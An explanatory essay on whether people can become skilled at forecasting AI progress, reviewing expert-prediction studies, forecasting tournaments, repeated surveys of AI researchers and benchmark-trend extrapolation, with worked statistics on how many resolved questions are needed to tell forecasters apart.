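Splitting the problem up is still useful. She can now see that another month of work on trends would hardly help, and that someone whose date differs from hers by fifteen years probably disagrees about $K$ or $s$. But her excellent record on $d$ is not a reason to place the same trust in her final date.

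### Armstrong and Sotala's case against AI dates

The best-known attempt to apply research on expertise to AI forecasts is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They checked predictions of when machines would match human mental abilities, a milestone not quite the same as transformative AI, against Shanteau's list of the task features that go with good and poor expert performance. The only feature they found that clearly favoured the experts was that people expect some errors. Most people who predict a date for AI never get feedback on it, which Armstrong and Sotala considered the key weakness.

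Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished between "grind" and "insight". Grind is progress that comes reliably from work and money, and people can often predict it reasonably well, as managers do with the release dates of video games. Insight is much harder to predict. Mathematicians seldom predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem, although they at least know what a proof would have to establish. Armstrong and Sotala objected that many forecasters treated human-level AI as a matter of grind, assuming it would arrive when computers reached the processing power of a brain, often without showing that no new ideas were needed.

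Experts may still be able to improve. The paper recommends dividing the problem into parts, building explicit models, making interim predictions, and training on related tasks that do provide feedback. Some forecasters already did these things, but a surprising number gave dates based only on a feeling.

Armstrong and Sotala also had a collection of 95 dated predictions from the 1950s onwards. They reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert ones. They wrote that the two groups' graphs looked almost identical, and in their abstract they called expert predictions indistinguishable from non-expert ones. This result seemed to confirm the theory, and Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh repeated it in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014).

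The finding came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a person was an expert. One column recorded how each person had reached their prediction, and 62 of its entries were "expert authority", the same as the number of supposed experts. That label seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. An AI researcher who used a model to support a predicted date was therefore counted as a non-expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups.

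Armstrong and Sotala agreed that Grace was right. Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that a misunderstanding about what his coding of the data meant had led to a flawed conclusion in the paper. He pointed out that Grace could find the mistake because he and Armstrong had made their data public.

The groups look different when people are sorted by what they actually do. The median dates below come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, and the percentages are Armstrong's, which Grace published with her correction. AGI researchers are those who work specifically on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities.

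| Group | Median date, predictions since 2000 | AI in 10–25 years | AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

These groups are very small. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which describes a cleaned version of the collection, only six futurists and six others had made predictions since 2000. The differences between groups also don't show that any of them is more accurate. AGI researchers may know something that other people don't, or people who expect AI soon may be more likely to become AGI researchers.

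So the paper no longer shows that experts predict like everyone else, but the corrected data don't show that they predict better either. The argument from Shanteau's features doesn't depend on those data, so the correction doesn't affect it. That argument gives a reason to expect poor performance where people have had no feedback, though it can't prove that any particular forecast is bad.

The finding that forecasters disagree widely also holds up. Armstrong and colleagues found a standard deviation of 26 years, excluding predicted dates after 2100. Some of that spread is unsurprising, because people made the predictions over six decades and had different evidence. The clustering at 10 to 25 years is weaker than it first appeared, although Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still showed it.

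The paper's comparison of later predictions with 15 failed ones was never strong evidence that the later ones would fail too. Both groups placed AI about the same number of years away, which suggests that people kept making the same guess out of habit. A prediction of "twenty years away" could still be right in 2010 after being wrong in 1970.

### Is purposeful practice enough?

A defender of AI forecasters could reply that hardly anyone outside music meets Ericsson's full definition, and that purposeful practice, which needs no teacher, should be enough. Forecasters can write down their predictions and reasons, review them later, and ask other people to criticise them.

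Dropping the requirement for a teacher is reasonable. Ericsson and Harwell discuss a study of chess players in which those with coaches had higher ratings but had also studied more on their own, and coaching showed no separate benefit. Ericsson thought self-directed study was probably less effective than study with a skilled teacher, though not useless. But purposeful practice still includes feedback. In 2020, Ericsson restated his criteria as five and said that purposeful practice meets all of them except the one about the teacher. A forecaster who can't find out how her twenty-year forecasts turned out lacks the feedback that solitary chess players get.

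Records and criticism provide another kind of feedback. A written forecast stops a forecaster from wrongly believing later that she was right all along. Once a question resolves, her written reasons help her work out whether she was right for those reasons. Critics can find some errors within minutes, such as ignoring data centres under construction or assuming without argument that faster computers are all that AI needs.

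Armstrong and Sotala suggested one exercise of this sort, which is to imagine that things a model of history ignores had gone differently and ask whether the model's pattern would still have held. They tried it on a model by the economist Robin Hanson, who used the timing of past revolutions to estimate when the next would come. If Europe had lacked large coal reserves, the industrial revolution might have come much later, so anyone who relies on Hanson's dates has to explain why such accidents don't matter. The exercise doesn't require resolved questions, but it can only show what a model assumes, so two people can do it well and still disagree about how much coal mattered.

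Criticism can therefore train someone to argue better, but it is uncertain how much that improves the accuracy of long-range forecasts. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, is a worrying example. The organisers, who included John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon, expected that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Some of them knew what computers could do from building computers or programming languages, and the group divided the problem sensibly into parts. Armstrong and colleagues judged that this forecast would have seemed the most reliable available, but it was wrong by decades.

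Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in the field who later co-authored the five-stage model of skill, did better. In 1965 he argued that early successes in AI kept leading to grand claims and then to disappointment, and he correctly predicted that the optimism of the day would fade too. He also claimed that computers could not deal with the ambiguity of human language. That looked right in 2014, when Armstrong and colleagues called his predictions "astoundingly prescient", but language models now cope with a great deal of ambiguity. A student who studied his success in 2014 would have learned partly the wrong lesson. He is also one outsider among many, and people remember him because so much of what he wrote came true.

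Under his own model, today's AI forecasters would be at different stages for different questions. Someone who has made hundreds of scored forecasts about test results and product releases might claim to be competent or even proficient at those, although no test exists to confirm it. The expert stage requires intuition built on thousands of earlier cases, which nobody has for the arrival of transformative AI. A person who forecasts it is probably still a novice at that task, however long she has worked in the field, because she has only general rules to follow, such as starting from a base rate.

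## How could skill at judging AI futures be measured?

Nobody yet has a test that shows whether one person judges the future of AI better than another. In other fields, psychologists can build such tests using a method that Ericsson and Jacqui Smith described in 1991, later known as the expert performance approach. The first step, on which the others depend, is to find a representative task that some people reliably do better than others and reproduce it under controlled conditions. Researchers then study how the best performers do it, for example by tracking their eye movements or asking them to think aloud. Finally, they investigate how those people acquired the skill and whether others can learn it through training.

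### What the approach did for chess

Chess results are a slow way to measure skill, because a game can last for hours and its result is only a win, a loss or a draw, which depends partly on the opponent. Ericsson had players choose moves in positions from masters' games, a faster task that goes back to the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot in the 1940s. Everyone faces the same positions, each answer takes only minutes, and later analysis can establish the best move. Ericsson, Perez and colleagues report in *The Measurement and Development of Professional Performance* that 10 to 20 minutes of such testing can measure chess skill almost as well as 50 to 200 hours of tournament games.

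Researchers could then look for what the strong players did differently. They found that chess masters can explore long sequences of moves in their heads, and can even play without seeing the board. In similar tests, elite tennis players could predict where a ball would land before their opponent hit it.

A test can be easy to score and still measure the wrong thing. Ericsson and colleagues recount a report on the psychological tests the US military used to select pilots in the Second World War. The tests predicted which candidates would fail flight training, but hardly predicted how those who passed performed in combat. Similarly, skill at forecasting next year's AI test scores may hardly predict skill at forecasting social transformation. Asking colleagues who is good at forecasting may not help either. In a later US military project, supervisors' ratings of soldiers correlated only about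 0.2 with the soldiers' scores on hands-on samples of their own jobs.

### What a test of AI forecasting would need

Each question needs a resolution clear enough that people who disagreed beforehand will agree on what happened, which is hard to achieve. One forecasting tournament asked whether artificial general intelligence would exist by 2030, as judged by whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says it does. That avoids an argument at the end, but forecasters then have to predict what Bostrom will say as well as how AI will develop. Open Philanthropy points out that even a precisely worded forecast may be impossible to check if the necessary data are private, or if an agency has stopped collecting them by the time the forecast comes due.

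The questions must also be numerous, reasonably independent, and hard enough to distinguish better forecasters from worse ones, but not so hard that no one can forecast them well. Almost anyone can predict that Norway will not build nuclear weapons, so asking about it would not help measure skill. The questions should also have some bearing on how AI might transform society, not only on its test scores.

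Forecasts also take longer to score than chess moves, however well the questions are written. A strong computer can evaluate a chess move straight away, without anyone playing out the game, but a forecast for 2030 can't be scored until then.

Four sorts of question are candidates for the representative task:

| Task | Example | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range capability | What will the top score on this maths test be in December? | Resolves within months | Weak link to the wider economy |
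| Adoption and economic effects | What share of US firms will use AI next year? | Closer to transformation | Slower, and hard to separate AI from other causes |
| Conditional | If a country requires licences for large AI models, will investment there fall? | Tests beliefs about cause and effect | Nobody can score it if the condition never occurs |
| Early indicators | Will an event that believers expect and sceptics doubt happen by 2032? | Separates rival views | Such events are few and take years |

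Capability questions are the easiest to write, but adoption questions deserve more weight than convenience alone would give them. However, a survey might find that half of firms use AI when most of those firms use it only to tidy up emails. Questions about wages, employment or output avoid this problem, but interest rates and recessions also affect the answers.

Conditional questions are useful because two people can reach the same forecast for opposite reasons. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the example of two people asked in 1997 whether North Korea would have nuclear weapons within ten years. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The other thinks the regime has a 90% chance of surviving but only a 20% chance of getting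 the bomb if it does. Both answer 18%, so a single question about the bomb gives them identical scores. Asking separately about the regime's survival would show who understood the country better. The drawback is that a conditional question can't be scored unless its condition occurs. If a fifth of the conditions occur, a hundred questions yield about twenty results.

### Finding the questions that separate rival views

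In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, published a method called conditional trees for choosing early indicators. Researchers ask people who disagree about a distant event which nearer events would change their minds. They then ask how likely each nearer event is, and how likely the distant one would be with and without it. The answers form a branching diagram, and the best questions are those where the distant event's probability differs greatly between branches.

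In an invented example, two forecasters disagree about whether transformative AI will arrive by 2045. The proposed indicator is whether US output per hour of work grows by more than 4% a year for three consecutive years before 2032.

| | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the indicator | 40% | 5% |
| Transformative AI if the indicator occurs | 90% | 48% |
| Transformative AI if it does not | 40% | 8% |
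| Transformative AI overall | 60% | 10% |

The last row follows from the others. For the believer, it is $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.60$. The two start 50 percentage points apart. The gap narrows to 42 points if productivity takes off (forecasts of 90% and 48%) and to 32 points if it doesn't (40% and 8%). A question about a maths test on which they both expect a high score would leave the gap unchanged.

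In 2032 it will be clear whose forecast of productivity was better, but not whether 90% or 48% was a sensible estimate of what follows a productivity boom, because that depends on an event that may be decades away. Conditional trees show what people disagree about and make it possible to test the part that resolves early.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The closest thing to a large test of judgment about AI's long-term future is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The tournament covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and its 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts in subjects related to these risks. The forum series *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but other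 accounts reverse the two figures.

Participants made forecasts, exchanged arguments and revised their answers over four months. Nobody would be left to collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the organisers mostly paid people for other things, such as persuasive arguments, accurate forecasts of intermediate events, and correct guesses about what other participants would say.

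By the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100, while the median domain expert gave 3%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither group materially changed the other's views, even though both had incentives to share their best arguments.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, blamed the format. He thought the discussion was spread over too many questions for participants to find the source of any disagreement. He also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants, so this may not hold for the whole tournament. Still, his observation raises doubt about what the comparison between experts and superforecasters measured.

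By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The institute analysed them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. AI had advanced faster than either group expected. These are the average probabilities they had given to what happened:

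| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

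Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and a rule that always predicts no change gets a perfect score on those. The same rule would have done very badly on the AI questions. The median of participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, though it did not beat the trend rule.

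### What four AI results can show

It is tempting to conclude that the domain experts understood AI better. To see how strong the evidence is, treat each group's averages as the forecasts of one person. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecaster would have given all of them together a probability of

$$0.093 \times 0.072 \times 0.201 \times 0.023 \approx 0.00003,$$

and the expert would have given them about 0.002, which is 65 times higher. That looks decisive. But progress in language models contributed to all four outcomes. Suppose instead that they were so closely tied together that a gold medal at the Olympiad guaranteed the other three. The joint probabilities would then be just 2.3% and 8.6%, and the expert's would be less than four times higher. The truth lies somewhere between these extremes, probably well towards the lower one.

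Another possible explanation for the experts' lead on AI is that people who choose to work on a technology tend to be optimistic about how fast it will advance. Domain experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but this made their climate forecasts less accurate. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also made the larger error about how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air.

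The institute also checked whether the participants who had forecast best so far held distinctive views about the risks by 2100. The correlations between short-run accuracy and long-run risk estimates were all close to zero, which weakens any claim that the best forecasters have shown AI risk to be either low or high.

It is weaker evidence that short-run skill is unrelated to long-run judgment. Most participants were already good forecasters, so their skill varied less, and scores from 38 questions are noisy. If those scores had a reliability of 0.25, for example, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as only $0.3 \times \sqrt{0.25} = 0.15$. Even a strong correlation would show only what accurate short-range forecasters believe about 2100, not whether they are right. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including the one about Bostrom, to which superforecasters gave 1% and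 domain experts 9%.

### How many questions would be enough?

Suppose that two forecasters answer the same questions, and that one of them is truly better by 0.02 on the Brier score. Chance affects each question, so her lead varies from one to the next with a standard deviation of 0.2. After $N$ independent questions, a 95% confidence interval extends about $1.96 \times 0.2/\sqrt{N}$ on either side of the observed average lead. For an observed lead of 0.02 to exclude zero, that distance can be no more than 0.02:

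$$N = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.2}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 384$$

Even with 384 questions, the observed lead will fall below the true one about half the time, and the interval will then include zero. The researchers would need about 785 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Someone who forecasts rain once a day makes 384 forecasts in less than 13 months, and the busiest forecaster in the St. Louis experiment would have made that many in about a year. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced 38 resolved questions in about three years. With 38 questions, the interval extends 0.064 either way, more than three times the difference that has to be detected. With the four AI results in the table, it extends almost 0.2 either way.

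Writing more questions seems the obvious remedy, and language models can now draft them by the hundred. But the calculation assumes independence, and AI questions often depend on one another. When one forecaster's leads on any two questions have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ questions are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, 384 questions are worth 19. Ten thousand are worth slightly less than 20, and no number of additional questions can get past 20.

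Rain on one day is related to rain on the next too, so the weather forecaster needs somewhat more than 384 days. But weather systems pass, so a wet week in March has little to do with a wet week in October. A test of AI forecasters would similarly need questions about different causes and different periods to make the answers more independent. Two hundred questions about this year's models mostly test one belief about this year. Asking new questions each year for a decade would be a better test, provided the same few assumptions don't determine the answers throughout.

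### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

A few researchers have waited for long-range forecasts to come due. While collecting forecasts for his study of political experts, Tetlock also asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to look much further ahead. Both groups estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group did the same for changes in national borders. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

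| Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Beating the base rates is an achievement because they are calculated from what happened, which nobody could have known in advance. In their 25-year forecasts, specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an average probability of 72% to countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9% to those that did not. The other forecasters, who were also highly educated, gave 52% and 13%. Specialists had no advantage in forecasts about borders.

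The proliferation specialists had presumably never seen the results of their own 25-year forecasts, so practice at making such forecasts can't explain their lead. They probably knew more about the subject. In a follow-up commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), Tetlock and colleagues take up a suggestion by the political scientist Daniel Treisman that expertise helps when events follow regular causes that outsiders don't easily see. A country that wants a bomb has to go through known technical steps, whereas borders change in too many ways for knowledge of one case to help much with the next. If that is right, an AI specialist might have an advantage in forecasting chip supply, which also depends on known technical steps, but much less of one in forecasting how governments will react to mass unemployment.

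The study is weak evidence, as Tetlock and colleagues admit. They had chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance. There were 4 specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became nuclear powers. The main comparison between specialists and others has 126 data points, but these often cover the same country in three periods, so they amount to far fewer than 126 independent tests.

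One event could also have reversed the ranking on a related question. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave, on average, a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. The arrival of transformative AI could likewise turn a good record into a bad one, or the reverse.

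### Scoring people against each other

Scoring long-range forecasts against outcomes could mean waiting until 2047 to find out who forecasts well today. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the subject as having slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies" for long-run outcomes. Reciprocal scoring is meant to get around this problem. Two groups of skilled forecasters answer the same question separately, and each person earns more the closer their answer is to the other group's median. The scores are available as soon as everyone has answered.

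The method relies on the truth being the obvious answer for people who can't confer to coordinate on. If a forecaster believes that the other group is competent and trying hard, her best guess at its answer is her own best estimate of the right one. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used the method for some of its prizes, and Astral Codex Ten notes that earlier experiments had validated it. But researchers can only compare the method with real accuracy on questions whose answers become known, and success on those doesn't guarantee success in forecasting the arrival of transformative AI.

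Reciprocal scoring rewards skilled people for mistakes they share. Suppose someone in 2022 had given AI a 60% chance of gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and the organisers had scored her against a group whose median was 2.3%, the superforecasters' average. If the penalty is the squared distance from that median, hers would have been $(0.60 - 0.023)^2 \approx 0.33$, and someone who repeated the consensus would have had no penalty. Once AI systems reached that standard, her Brier score on the question would have been 0.16, compared with 0.95 for the consensus forecast (lower is better).

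Reciprocal scoring can still encourage people to take a distant question seriously, and it may expose estimates that forecasters can't defend to others. But a forecaster who trained on reciprocal scores, which provide fast, plentiful feedback, could become very good at predicting what other forecasters believe without getting better at forecasting AI.

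## Has rapid AI progress since 2020 given forecasters a practice loop?

AI now advances so quickly that forecasters can check some of their predictions within weeks. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes predictions made in mid-January about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. By early March, the forecast for a leading measure of how well AI handles software tasks already looked clearly too low. With enough predictions that can be checked this quickly, AI forecasters might learn from outcomes, as weather forecasters do.

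Quick answers complete a practice loop only if they make the next attempt better. We can test this by checking whether errors shrink from one round of forecasts to the next, preferably among the same people, because a new group may beat an old one by having better data or easier questions. In the Good Judgment Project, people who came back for another year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, so we can't assume that forecasters improve.

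### The same survey, six years apart

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay and beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds. For each milestone, they gave the year by which they thought AI had a 50% chance of reaching it. Alexander compared the median answers with what had happened by 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The researchers had placed six milestones too early and six too late, so they showed no bias in either direction. Their only bad miss was Angry Birds, where they had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best players by then.

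Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions. This time nine milestones arrived before the median date and none after it. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey ended, met five milestones the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. They also expected AI to need until 2027 to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker, although Alexander and his fellow judges agreed that a program had reached that standard in 2019.

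Only 45 of the 740 people who answered in 2022 had also answered in 2016, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that anyone failed to learn, though it does suggest that the good result in 2016 was partly luck. Between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later. It would not have moved if the researchers had a fixed date in mind, and it would have moved six years if they always said "about six years away". The actual shift was halfway between the two, and Alexander suspects that many of them gave whatever distance sounded reasonable. That distance happened to be about right in 2016, so good scores would have encouraged them to keep giving the same answers just as those answers were about to become wrong.

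### A contest with yearly results

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a more regular source of feedback in August 2021. He paid for a contest on Hypermind, a platform for professional forecasters, with a prize pool of $5,000 per question. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would achieve on each of four tests by 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

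Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported the first results. The best score on MATH, the competition mathematics test, had been 6.9% in 2021. The forecasters expected 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, the test of 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected on a video-recognition test, but somewhat slower on a test of how well models recognise images altered to fool them.

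Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, which may have made some forecasters look more confident than they were. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, whose members had no such limit. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that AI would score above 50.3% on MATH in 2026, a score it had already reached in 2022.

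The timing of the MATH result shows how misleading a single outcome can be. Google published the score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been about six points too high. The forecasters would then have had reason to lower their next estimates, even though their understanding of AI would have been the same.

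The following year's results come closest to a test of learning between rounds. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, which he later scored in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile. The combined forecast of users on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well as his.

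After large errors on both MATH and MMLU, Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH this time, but the MMLU result was again far outside the range they expected. Their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5% when Steinhardt calculated that combining two published techniques would already give 74.2%. There are no published figures for individual forecasters, though, and one participant wondered whether some of the forecasts were old ones that nobody had updated.

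Steinhardt warns that two results are too few to prove much. He learned more from his written reasons, which he could check separately from the score. He had listed several developments that might raise the MATH record. Most of them happened, and he judged that their effects were plausibly about as large as he had predicted. But he had forgotten that larger models usually learn from more data as well, and that the next record-holder might have had less specialised training in mathematics than the last one. He could correct both mistakes in his next forecast, so this is a practice loop, though only for one person and one kind of question.

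### A good year for forecasts of test scores

A larger group forecast AI's progress during 2025. AI Digest, a website about AI trends, recruited 421 people through its newsletter and posts on X. Most were fairly junior in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives these results:

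| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
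| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The 2025 forecasts of test scores were much better than those in Steinhardt's first round. In 2021 the forecasters predicted only 13% of the rise on MATH (5.8 of 43.4 points). In 2025 the median predicted rise was 57% of the actual rise on Cybench, 74% on OSWorld and nearly 100% on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, while the forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was too high. People could also give a range they were 80% confident would contain the result. On each of the five tests, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, so their uncertainty was about right.

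The improvement may not have come from practice, because different people answered questions about different tests. Forecasters in 2021 had seen hardly any models attempt MATH, whereas forecasters in 2025 could look at several years of rapid gains on similar tests. Better data can improve a forecast without the forecaster becoming more skilled, much as better computer models improved weather forecasts.

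The forecasters also reacted too strongly to news. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was around 10% above it. Epoch AI's reviewer admits he made the same mistake in May 2025, when he expected the score to pass 50% comfortably by the end of the year.

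Forecasters who expect very rapid progress can overestimate it. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over most of the work of AI research. When they later graded it, they found that events had moved more slowly than they had forecast. Kokotajlo still did well in the 2025 survey, placing 41st out of 413, and 8th among the 138 who answered before o3, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. His worst result relative to other forecasters was on RE-Bench, where he expected faster progress than occurred. The record therefore doesn't support the idea that AI always moves faster than people expect.

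The same organisers ran a survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. If enough people took part in both years, comparing their scores would directly test whether they had learned, but most of the questions do not resolve until the end of 2026.

### An expert panel that asks the same people again

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is better designed to detect improvement. Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has used it to ask new questions each month of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters, as well as a separate group representing the general public. Because the institute keeps asking the same people, it could eventually score them round by round.

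One early forecast was much too low. In November and December 2025, the median expert on the panel expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert "is substantially underestimating" progress.

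The gap looks smaller when counted in problems. One reader commented on the institute's post that there were only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. A score of 14% would have meant about two. When the panelists answered, four models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. Three extra problems on one test are weak evidence about experts in general, though experts had also underestimated AI test scores in the 2022 tournament.

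Another forecast began to look too low before the survey had closed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is the length of software task they can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. When a later LEAP survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, the horizon had risen by 84% of the increase that experts expected over eight months.

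The median expert also expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030. Growing from 1.5 hours to eight takes about 2.4 doublings. METR has estimated two doubling times for horizons at a 50% success rate. Even at the slower one, 207 days, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027. Experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on computing power. But if they just didn't think to extend the trend, practice with charts could correct that error.

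The institute also compared the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in this survey with their answers in the panel's first survey, in the summer of 2025. Both times they rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale of technological impact, where electricity is an example of level 8 and agriculture of level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individuals changed their rating by less than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

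These changes are reactions to news, and nobody will know before 2040 whether they made the forecasts more accurate. Surveys of AI researchers have the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That shift alone doesn't show whether the researchers were learning from experience or overreacting to headlines. The paper says the field still lacks, among other things, resolved forecasts for checking calibration.

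The claim that AI forecasters are learning from fast feedback is unproven. Errors on yearly test-score questions were smaller in 2025 than in 2022, but nobody has published scores showing that the same group improved over several rounds. AI questions may also be unusually hard. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple rule based on past frequencies by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on those about AI. The margin may be smaller because Metaculus chose harder questions about AI, and 56 questions is a small sample.

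### Which trend should a forecaster extend?

Even a forecaster who gets regular results can have trouble deciding what to correct. For example, METR's 50% time horizon, the length of the longest task that a model completes half the time, doubled every 207 days in data from 2019 to 2025, but every 89 days in data since 2024.

Suppose that in August 2025 she knows the 50% horizon of OpenAI's new model, GPT-5, which METR put at 214 minutes. She wants to forecast the horizon of a leading model 182 days later. If the horizon doubles every $d$ days, her forecast in minutes is

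$$214 \times 2^{182/d}$$

The slower rate, $d = 207$, gives about 390 minutes, and the faster rate, $d = 89$, gives about 880. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 after those 182 days, and METR measured its horizon at 719 minutes. The slower trend's forecast was 46% too low, and the faster trend's was 22% too high.

The forecaster could correct for this by using the faster trend next time, but could not have used its 89-day figure in August 2025. METR published that figure in January 2026 and calculated it partly from models released after GPT-5. The trend should therefore fit recent results better, and that fit doesn't show that it forecasts well.

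METR also revised its method between the two measurements, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If the revision took the full 20% off GPT-5's horizon, the starting point would be about 171 minutes, and the two forecasts would be about 315 and 706 minutes. The faster trend would then look almost exactly right instead of too high. The doubling time implied by the two models would fall from 104 days to 88. The forecaster needs the revised figure for GPT-5 to tell how much of her error came from her view of AI and how much from the change in measurement.

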